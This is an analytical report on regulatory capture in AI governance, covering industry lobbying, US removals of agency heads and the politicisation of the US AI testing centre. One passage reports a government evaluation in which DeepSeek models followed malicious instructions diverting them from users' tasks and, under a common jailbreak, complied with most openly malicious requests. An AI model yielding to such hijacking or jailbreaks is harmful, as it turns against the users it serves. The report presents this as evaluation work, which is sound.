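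Boeing kept throughout its delegated authority to approve designs under the FAA's supervision. But the FAA took back Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for finished MAX planes in 2019 and finished 787s in 2022. It returned part of that authority on 29 September 2025, when Boeing and FAA inspectors began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. A few months earlier, the FAA had renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years. In October 2025 it raised the production limit to 42 planes a month.

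When the door plug blew out, FAA inspectors had been issuing every MAX certificate for more than four years, including the one for that plane. Taking back this authority did not help them discover that bolts were missing behind a finished wall after a repair Boeing had failed to document. An oversight body that recovers its formal authority may still depend on the company for evidence.

### How AI companies influence the people who write the rules

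AI regulators have a similar problem with expertise. Dickinson points out that lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those who know more, which in AI mostly means the dominant technology companies. Harm from AI may also be harder to trace. A plane crash leaves wreckage and flight recorders, and independent investigators spend months on the cause. If weak rules let a flawed AI system reject thousands of loan applications, the applicants may never learn why they were rejected.

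Much of the influence over AI policy is informal, so researchers have had to rely on the people who see it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society. Most were American. The interviewer showed them a table of ways in which industry influences policy, asked what was missing from it, and asked which were most relevant to general-purpose AI. These four came up most often:

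| Channel | Interviews out of 17 | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies hold workshops for policymakers on which risks from AI matter most |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet legislators privately or at dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Researchers depend on companies for money and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |

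Agenda-setting came first because it can limit the options before anyone drafts a law. Interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. Interviewees also worried that legislators might treat voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as the default for what a law should require. But Wei and colleagues say that self-regulation is often beneficial, and that a good voluntary policy can give lawmakers a useful model.

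Information management is the channel that most closely resembles what happened at Boeing. A company that decides which test results to show can influence a regulator without threatening or paying anybody. Academic capture makes this harder to correct, because the academics a regulator could consult instead may also depend on the company. At a conference on AI ethics, one interviewee asked a small circle of critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with the AI company DeepMind, and a large share had.

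The interviews show what informed outsiders believed, and the prepared table may have influenced their answers. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the interviews left out the people with the most direct knowledge. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. None suggested that companies were trying to capture it by restructuring regulators, perhaps because so few AI regulators existed in early 2024.

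### Lobbying over the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the best case for examining what such influence achieves, because companies lobbied over it for years and the EU records some lobbying contacts. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with industry. Others described attempts to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the amount of computing power above which a model would count as advanced.

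Two interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. He had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry, but after joining the French AI company Mistral he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from some of the Act's requirements. His change of role caused no reaction comparable to the protests over courts in Poland or Israel, even though journalists covered it widely.

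The companies got only part of what they wanted. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct should govern the most general models, but the final Act imposed binding duties on the models' developers, with some exemptions for open-source models. The companies' influence may have mattered more afterwards, when officials worked out the details. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who found that the code of practice for these models grew weaker over successive drafts, and that protections for human rights eventually became optional.

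The Commission then took up the industry's call to "simplify" the Act. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lobbying is one plausible reason for the postponement. Another is that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. But one of the experts interviewed in 2024 had suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing the work of standards bodies. If that was true of these standards, the companies helped create the delay that then justified postponing the law.

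### Counting capture in news stories

Birhane and colleagues tried to measure how often different methods of influence appear in the news. Seven researchers met weekly for 10 months and developed a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They read 100 news articles and found 249 instances.

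The articles came from two sets. The team drew 25 at random from stories its experts had shared with one another, and used them to test the list. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, covering the final negotiations on the AI Act and international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The team narrowed more than 24,000 search results to 181 articles by publisher and headline, then sampled the 75 from those.

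Two people coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and kept only the labels they could agree on. This is a recognised way to handle difficult categories, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team using the same list could easily get a different total.

The most common mechanisms included attempts to shape public debate and evasion of existing laws on subjects such as privacy, copyright and competition. In 49 of the articles, the coders also found arguments that served to justify the influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. Some of these categories are broader than capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. Breaking a privacy law does not give a company control of the privacy regulator, and a chief executive's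 complaint about red tape may be justified.

News stories are also a poor guide to how common each method is, because they are most likely to miss the methods that attract the least attention. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the experts had collected but in only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. For revolving-door appointments, the figures were 24 and 5 percent. These gaps probably reflect how the team chose the articles and what a news agency considers worth reporting. Lobbying can hardly have been rare during the AI Act negotiations, given the Commission's record of meetings.

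Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any of the mechanisms changed policy. Their study is most useful as a catalogue of what to look for. Their conclusion that governments should treat capture by AI companies as an emergency depends more on other research and their own judgement than on the 249 instances.

### What companies tell regulators in writing

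US agencies usually invite written comments before they issue a rule, which leave a better record than private meetings. Some scholars fear that companies use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material that only the companies can interpret. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

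In comments of the same length, businesses cited fewer sources than every group except individuals, and less than half as many as universities and civil society groups. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Companies mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited far more legal and government sources than individual companies did, so companies may leave the more formal arguments to the associations that represent them.

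Businesses did not rely unusually heavily on their own research either. About 16 percent of the research works they cited came from their own organisation, compared with 40 percent for universities. But 64 percent of businesses' self-citations were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed. Thirty-eight organisations, including companies, universities and civil society groups, accounted for more than half of all self-citations.

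Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This fits the earlier interviews, in which nine experts mentioned withholding or selecting information and only one mentioned flooding officials with it. Readers can't tell from a comment what the commenter left out, and a count of Boeing's citations would likewise have missed its most important evidence about MCAS.

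The study does not show whether regulators acted on the comments, and many of the proposals have not led to rules. Research on other subjects is mixed. Tran and colleagues review some studies that find well-resourced businesses have disproportionate influence over final rules. But Alexander Love's 2026 analysis of 854 federal rules found that when agencies cited a comment, they made no related change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Agencies may cite comments partly to protect themselves in court.

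### The charge that safety rules protect large developers

Many opponents of AI regulation argue that large developers support safety rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. This is Stigler's theory applied to AI, and it has some merit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for a new agency to license the most capable models. A licence costing a few million dollars would be a small expense for a company that spends billions, but it could keep a start-up out of the market.

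Large companies may also want the law to require what they already do. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that this would spare the companies new costs while forcing their competitors up to the same level. Such a rule might still benefit the public if the existing practice is a good one, so an advantage for incumbents does not by itself show that a rule is against the public interest.

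There is little evidence that companies have pursued this strategy. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on using AI policy to affect competition, and most of the experts were more worried about weak rules or none at all. One of the three argued that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Another thought that developers had no reason to seek protection because they had not yet commercialised their products, but that reason has lost its force since early 2024. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* opposes a central AI regulator partly because it could be captured, yet acknowledges that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. Large firms have more often exploited existing rules.

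Companies' private lobbying also tends to contradict the charge. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They cite Billy Perrigo's 2023 report in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category while Altman was calling for global regulation. A company that wanted strict rules as a barrier against rivals would have had little reason to do this.

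Accusing others of capture can also be a lobbying tactic. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies' accusations, citing examples that include statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups and has since helped finance a super PAC, a political fund that can spend without limit on elections. Meta released its models openly and stood to lose from rules restricting this. Both companies had as much to gain from weak rules as Altman might have had from strict ones, though that doesn't make them wrong about licensing.

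### How to tell the two kinds of capture apart

A company might publicly support regulation to exclude rivals, to head off something stricter, or because it believes in the rule. Comparing what companies ask for in private with what the resulting rules do would provide better evidence than public statements do.

| Evidence | Suggests protection from rivals | Suggests weaker oversight |
|---|---|---|
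| Private drafts and meetings | The company asks for licences or costly duties that also apply to small developers | The company asks for exemptions, voluntary codes or later deadlines |
| Costs of compliance | They take a much larger share of newcomers' budgets | They fall for the companies that pose the greatest risk |
| Effects after the rule begins | Fewer new developers enter than in similar markets without the rule | The regulator sees less evidence or stops penalising known breaches |

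A rule's threshold is especially useful for judging whether the rule protects large developers from start-ups. A duty that applies only to models costing hundreds of millions of dollars to train probably doesn't, though it may still favour the richest large developers. A licence that every developer needs could protect large developers a great deal. Researchers could also compare successive drafts of a law with the dates of companies' meetings and submissions, to see whether the text changed after a request. But officials might have accepted the request because it was sensible, so researchers would also need to consider requests from other groups and the reasons officials gave.

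By these tests, the record on the AI Act suggests that companies mostly wanted weaker oversight, since they sought exemptions, higher thresholds and delay. However, a company can pursue both aims by supporting licences for the industry and then asking for lenient treatment under them. Its internal messages about why it took each position would be the most revealing evidence. In Boeing's case, congressional investigators obtained such messages only after the second crash.

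## Firing the heads of regulators: the FTC, the Federal Reserve and Britain's competition authority

Boeing gained its influence over the FAA without removing anyone from office. A president can try to change how a regulator behaves more quickly by dismissing the people who run it. In March 2025, two months into his second term, Donald Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In August he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Both attempts were completely public. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the FTC dismissals by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The same day, it voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* to keep Cook in office for the time being.

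### The protection that dated from 1935

The United States has no general AI regulator. The FTC comes closest, because its power to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices covers much of what AI companies promise their customers and do to them. Its 1914 statute provides for five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

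Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, without alleging any of these faults. Humphrey sued but died before the case ended, and his heirs won his back pay in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). A unanimous Court held that Congress could shield the FTC's work from the president because the agency mainly filled in the details of laws and judged cases under them. The ruling infuriated Roosevelt, and Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurrence in *Slaughter* quotes a Roosevelt adviser who thought it may have prompted the court-packing plan more than any other decision of 1935.

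Congress treated the ruling as permission to create more such agencies. Within weeks, the House added the same protection to the bill that created the National Labor Relations Board, and dozens of other agencies followed over the decades. But from 2010 the Court repeatedly refused to extend the ruling to new kinds of agency. After *Seila Law*, the 2020 case about the consumer finance regulator, the ruling covered little more than commissions with several members.

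### What Trump gained at the FTC

Trump did not need the dismissals to control the FTC. He had already named a Republican chair, and the previous chair, a Democrat, had resigned, which left two members from each party. His nominee for the empty seat was awaiting Senate confirmation, which came in April and would have given Republicans a three-to-two majority.

The dismissals removed the FTC's minority commissioners, who rarely win votes but see the agency's files and can publish their objections. In December 2025 the remaining Republicans cancelled an order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and cited the president's AI policy as a reason. Republican commissioners had opposed the order in 2024, so a three-to-two majority would probably have cancelled it too, but the dismissals left nobody inside the commission to write a dissent.

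In letters to the two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, Trump said their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He alleged no misconduct. Both commissioners sued. Bedoya then resigned, and the trial court dismissed his claims as moot, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The court ordered Slaughter's return, and the appeals court refused to suspend that order because the Supreme Court had answered the same question in 1935. The Supreme Court suspended the order in September 2025 and took the case.

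Slaughter therefore spent most of the litigation out of office, as Martin's account of official channels would predict. Trump dismissed dozens of protected officials, and members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

### The majority's argument and the dissent

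Chief Justice John Roberts based his opinion on the Constitution's statement that "the executive Power" belongs to a president. He reasoned that one person cannot carry out every law, so a president needs subordinates, and he can answer for them only if he can dismiss them. When the Constitution was written, most states had weak governors who shared power with councils. Roberts argued that the founders knew this arrangement and chose a single president instead, so that voters would know whom to blame. He also relied on the First Congress, which in 1789 debated who could remove the heads of the new departments and, in his reading, recognised that the president had that power.

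The FTC was then an easy case for the majority. It writes binding rules, judges alleged violations itself and sues companies in federal court, and the Court had already called each of these powers executive. Roberts added that taking an agency out of the president's control does not make it neutral and often makes it more dependent on Congress. He also objected that Slaughter's position had no obvious limit. If Congress could protect any official whenever protection seemed reasonable, it could take most of the Justice Department or the Environmental Protection Agency away from the president.

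Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes a simpler version of this argument from James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations. He does not think independent agencies exist, because everything in government has to belong to one of its three branches.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, which the other two liberal justices joined, begins by noting that the Constitution does not mention removal. In her view, this leaves the question to Congress and the president, who had agreed for about 140 years that some agencies should operate at a distance from party politics. More than a dozen presidents had accepted such agencies. She also argues that Congress gave the agencies their powers on the understanding that no president would fully control them, so the Court is giving the president powers that Congress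 never meant him to have.

Sotomayor also argued that the other safeguards depend on protection from being fired. Limiting each party to three seats and setting seven-year terms achieve little if the president can fire every member from the other party at any time. She pointed to the FTC, which had two members left, both Republicans. She worried that a president could use such agencies to punish enemies and do favours for allies.

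Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared part of this worry. Independent agencies also make rules and judge cases, and the president now controls those powers as well. A company that has displeased the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, he wrote, but not coordinated action by several. Congress granted these powers by simple majority, but a president would probably veto an attempt to take them back, so Congress may need two-thirds of both chambers to do it. He proposed that courts stop Congress from delegating so much power.

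As with elected control in general, the majority's argument is stronger for broad policy, such as the FTC's 2024 attempt to ban most agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, than for judgements about a single company. Few voters will choose a president because of how the FTC treated one AI developer, but that developer's executives will know they need to please the president.

Trump welcomed the ruling for "greatly increasing Presidential Power at a time when it is most needed", Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports. Slaughter said presidents could now replace watchdogs with "lapdogs", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. Democrats in Congress condemned the decision but, as the minority in both chambers, could not reverse it.

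### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

Trump wanted the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates faster, and Cook's term as a governor was not due to end until 2038. On 20 August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency published a letter accusing her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed. Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" and on 25 August sent her a letter firing her. No president had previously tried to fire a Fed governor in the bank's 111-year history.

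Trump gave a reason this time, which he had not done at the FTC. The Fed's statute allows removal only "for cause", and the Supreme Court had already hinted that it would respect that limit. In May 2025 it let Trump keep two officials from other agencies out of office while they sued, but said that the Fed was different because of its structure and history. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) reports that Justice Elena Kagan called the distinction a "puzzle", since the Fed's independence rested on the same legal foundations as the other agencies' independence.

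The government argued that only the president could judge what counted as cause for dismissing a Fed governor, not that the Fed's protection was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court rejected this because it would in effect let him dismiss governors at will. Roberts wrote that whether misconduct counts as cause depends partly on how serious it is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Otherwise any past mistake could become a pretext for dismissal, and governors would have this in mind when they voted on interest rates.

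Cook won on a narrower ground. The Court held that the statute entitled her to know the evidence against her and to have a way and a deadline to respond, and Trump had given her neither. It also held that courts may keep a governor in office while she contests her dismissal, which Slaughter had been unable to secure. The Court did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and Trump may try again after giving her a hearing. There was no sign by then that a criminal investigation of her was moving forward, according to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook*.

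Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. They argued that a president must control the FTC but not the Fed because the founders had kept monetary policy away from presidents, since the First Congress created a national bank in 1791 whose directors answered to private shareholders. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who voted against Trump's opponents in both cases, saw "serious tension" between the rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) describes the Fed's constitutional position as still unsettled because *Cook* was a ruling on a temporary order. But five justices said explicitly that the for-cause protection for Fed governors is valid.

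### Markets, senators and the Fed's chair

Investors reacted more to threats against Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, than to the attempt to dismiss Cook. On 21 April 2025, after Trump called Powell a "major loser", the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 2.4 percent. The next evening Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell, and the index rose 1.7 percent the following day. Tariff news also moved prices that week, so the threats to Powell explain only part of these changes. In July, reports that Trump was about to dismiss Powell pushed down shares and the dollar within minutes, and shares recovered once Trump played the reports down.

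The day after Trump's letter to Cook, the S&P 500 rose 0.4 percent. Cook was only one of seven governors, and investors may have expected the courts to protect her. If they did, their confidence in the courts weakened the market reaction that was supposed to deter the president.

The most effective resistance in Congress came from Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina. In January 2026 Powell revealed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas in a criminal investigation of his Senate testimony about renovations to the Fed's buildings. He called the investigation a pretext for pressuring the Fed over interest rates. Tillis said he would oppose every nominee to the Fed until the matter was resolved. Republicans had a 13 to 11 majority on the Senate Banking Committee, so his vote alone could produce a tie and stall a nomination.

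Trump needed that committee's support for Kevin Warsh, his choice to replace Powell when Powell's term as chair ended in May. Prosecutors closed the investigation in April, Tillis dropped his objection, and the Senate confirmed Warsh in May. Tillis had already decided not to run again, so Trump could not threaten him with a primary challenger, as he could most other Republican senators.

Public opinion probably helped less. In December 2025 Gallup found that 44 percent of Americans approved of how Powell was doing his job, compared with 36 percent for Trump. Powell's rating was still below half, and there were no mass protests in his defence like those over the courts in Israel.

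The pressure on the Fed had a mixed result for Trump. He got the chair he wanted by waiting for a term to end, much as Roosevelt waited to get the Supreme Court he wanted. The attempt to remove Cook has so far hurt him more than it helped. The Supreme Court has now said that a court can review a president's reasons for dismissing a governor and keep her in office while she sues, neither of which was clear before.

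### Why the Fed found defenders

The Fed had a legal advantage that no campaign by the FTC's supporters could have matched. The majority looked for precedents from the founding era, and the Fed could cite two national banks. The FTC dates from 1914, and the majority rejected the three early boards that the dissent offered as precedents, holding that presidents could have removed those boards' members too.

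The financial stakes also mattered, including to the justices. Kavanaugh wrote that even temporary doubt about the Fed's independence could cause turmoil in the American and world economies, and he refused to take that risk. Anyone who holds dollars, government bonds or a mortgage can lose from a politically controlled central bank, and bond prices reflect the expected loss immediately. Former Treasury secretaries filed a brief making this argument. The companies with the most at stake in the FTC's work are those it investigates, and many of them would prefer a weaker commission. Consumers gain from that work, but each gains only a little, an imbalance Stigler described.

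Senators had leverage over the Fed because Trump urgently wanted a new chair and they could refuse to confirm one. At the FTC, he could govern through the members he already had and leave the Democratic seats empty, so refusing to confirm nominees would only have kept the commission small.

In both cases, the chance of being noticed (q in the condition set out earlier) was close to 1. The cases differed in how much the president could lose (L) and how many people had both a reason and the means to react (r). A new AI regulator would be much more like the FTC. It would have no founding-era predecessor, and the companies it affected most would often benefit if it were weak. Investors might come to depend on it if its approval made AI products easier to insure or sell, but that would take years.

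### Britain's competition authority

The British government faced much less conflict when it replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Marcus Bokkerink stepped down on 21 January 2025 under pressure from ministers, who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. The business secretary appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said publicly that the government wanted someone who shared its strategy.

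The choice looked especially awkward because the CMA was investigating cloud computing, where Amazon is one of the two largest suppliers in Britain. Campaign groups and some competition specialists accused the government of giving in to large technology companies. But the government had a large majority in Parliament, Bokkerink did not go to court, and the appointment stood. In May ministers also issued formal guidance for the CMA to give more weight to growth and investment.

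The CMA has still acted against large technology companies since then. In July 2025 its cloud inquiry recommended that the CMA consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft, and in October the CMA gave Google and Apple a legal status that allows it to impose such rules on them. Its March 2025 decision that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fell outside its merger powers helped both companies, but it had reached similar conclusions about Amazon's and Google's investments in the AI company Anthropic in 2024, before the chair changed.

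This evidence does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The government openly changed the regulator's priorities, which elected ministers are entitled to do, and nobody has shown that Amazon obtained the appointment. The effect may be in cases the CMA never opened, which outsiders cannot count. The episode does show that a government can publicly replace a regulator's chair with a former executive of a company under investigation and face almost no political consequences.

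### Two American boards with little public support

Trump also dismissed members of little-known advisory and supervisory boards. In January 2025 he removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. One was the computer scientist Edward Felten. That left one member, and the board needs three to conduct much of its business. Two of the dismissed members won in a trial court that May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling.

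In April 2026 Trump dismissed the 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university research in AI and other fields. Board members served six-year terms, but the statute did not explicitly protect them from removal. Scientists objected, but they had no leverage over him comparable to the bond market or a Senate vote.

### What Congress can still give an AI regulator

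After *Slaughter*, Congress almost certainly cannot create an AI commission that writes rules for developers, penalises them and has members whom the president cannot dismiss. The Congressional Research Service lists several other ways to limit his control, and the Court left some questions open. The table applies both to AI.

| Form of independence | Can Congress still create it? | Main weakness |
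|---|---|---|
| Removal protection for members of a commission that makes rules, judges cases or sues developers | Almost certainly not | |
| Removal protection for a body that only investigates and reports | Undecided | It could not order a developer to do anything |
| Job protection for technical staff | Yes under current precedents, but *Slaughter* puts them in doubt | The president can move some posts out of the protected civil service |
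| Senate approval of members | Yes | It does not prevent dismissal |
| A minimum number of members, or votes from both parties, for any decision | Probably | Dismissals can leave the regulator unable to act |
| Required hearings, evidence and published reasons | Yes | The regulator can avoid them by doing nothing |
| Money from outside the annual budget | Yes, since *Slaughter* concerned only removal | The members who spend it still answer to the president |

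Congress cannot easily get around the ruling by giving the job to the Fed. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court said in a footnote that it was not endorsing new regulatory powers for the Fed that have little to do with monetary policy.

Voting rules offer some protection against a president who wants to use the regulator to punish developers he dislikes. If a penalty needed the vote of at least one member from the other party, his own appointees could not impose it alone. But the same rule would help a president who wanted no regulation. He could dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty, and the regulator would lack the votes to penalise anyone. The privacy board is an example of how quickly this can happen.

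Job protection for technical staff matters more in AI than in most fields, because few people can test an advanced model. *Slaughter* did not decide whether the president may dismiss lower-ranking officials at will. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that law professor Gillian Metzger thinks its language is broad enough to give him direct control over virtually all federal employees. Gorsuch notes that a 2026 rule had already allowed tens of thousands more posts to be reclassified as policy jobs without the usual protection. An evaluator in such a job would have reason to worry about reporting that a politically favoured company's model is dangerous.

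The most promising route is to separate testing from enforcement. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court cited an older distinction between the power to sue, which is executive, and investigative work that helps Congress legislate. The Government Accountability Office already works on that basis. It belongs to Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. A similar body could test AI models and publish results that the president disliked, if the law gave it access to the models. It could not stop a developer from releasing a model that failed its tests, because that power would remain with an agency whose head the president can fire.

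## The US government's AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

The United States already has a body that tests AI models and leaves enforcement to others. It belongs to the executive branch and has no statute of its own, unlike the Government Accountability Office. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

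### What the centre does

The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and gives them feedback. It also evaluates foreign models. In 2025 it compared three models from China's DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from a user's task. When testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

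Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models, so politics already influenced what it studied. But the centre published its figures, so readers could check Lutnick's claim against them.

The centre cannot license a model or delay its release. Transformer's July 2026 analysis *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law obliges developers or other agencies to listen to the centre. An executive order Trump signed in June 2026 expressly rules out mandatory licensing of new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

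The centre has never been independent in law, although the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department. No statute sets out its duties or gives its director a fixed term or protection from removal, so it had no such protection to lose in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Its money comes mainly from the annual budget. Developers decide whether it may examine their unreleased models, and the administration decides what it may publish.

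### From Burns's removal to the halt in publication

In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising where Burns had worked. Chris Fall, a neuroscientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced him.

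At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, The Information reported this only in October, citing a senior Commerce official.

In May the Commerce Department took down an announcement on its website that the centre would test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished the executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

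Trump signed the order on 2 June, asking developers to submit advanced models voluntarily for up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, an intelligence agency) and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of designing a classified testing process. Some officials complained that this duplicated the centre's work. Within about a week, Cairncross and others had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The centre continued to test models internally.

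Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not say why. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that in the same month the White House had left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

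Officials had said the halt in publication was temporary. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Other parts of the order may have taken longer, but in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had still not resumed publishing research.

Some of the centre's work still reaches the public. On 28 October the AI company Scale released DualChem, a set of tests for risks from AI in chemistry, which it produced with the centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Other agencies can use the benchmark to test models, but it does not replace the halted assessments, which contained the government's own findings about particular models.

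### The reporting line to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and wanted anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Two unnamed people are weak evidence, but The Information had reported something similar in October from a source with the opposite interest. A White House official told it that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the move was needed. The two reports differ on whether the arrangement was formal and how many people it covered, but agree that the White House was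 taking a direct part in running the centre. Neither report shows that anyone changed a test result.

| Change in 2026 | Part of independence affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The White House removes Burns (April) | Dismissal | Widely reported; the motive comes from press reports |
| The executive order gives classified testing to other agencies (June) | Mandate | The published order |
| The centre stops publishing assessments (June) | Publication | Unnamed people, and the absence of new reports |
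| NIST's director becomes acting head (July) | Appointment | Official statement |
| Staff report to the White House (autumn) | Reporting line | Unnamed current and former officials |

The name change in autumn 2026 probably had little to do with the centre itself. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (FIRE's *Can Trump force Americans to call AI ‘super intelligence’?*). The Pentagon renamed its own AI office in November and said its programmes would continue unchanged (The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026)). The 2025 renaming is better evidence of the centre's purpose, because it removed the word "safety" and officials tied it to a change of focus.

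### Whether the administration turned oversight against Anthropic

Burns lost his job during a wider dispute between the government and his former employer, Anthropic. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw both from the public. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. Lutnick then said that Anthropic had dealt with the government's safety concerns, although his department reserved the right to reconsider.

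The removal of Burns is the best evidence of hostility to Anthropic. The administration could reasonably argue that a director should not oversee tests of his former employer's models, but Burns could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic. The administration also tolerated similar ties to another developer. Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July, according to Transformer. The comparison is imperfect because a director has more influence than a head of safety. But some officials also told the Wall Street Journal that they blamed the feud with Anthropic for Burns's removal.

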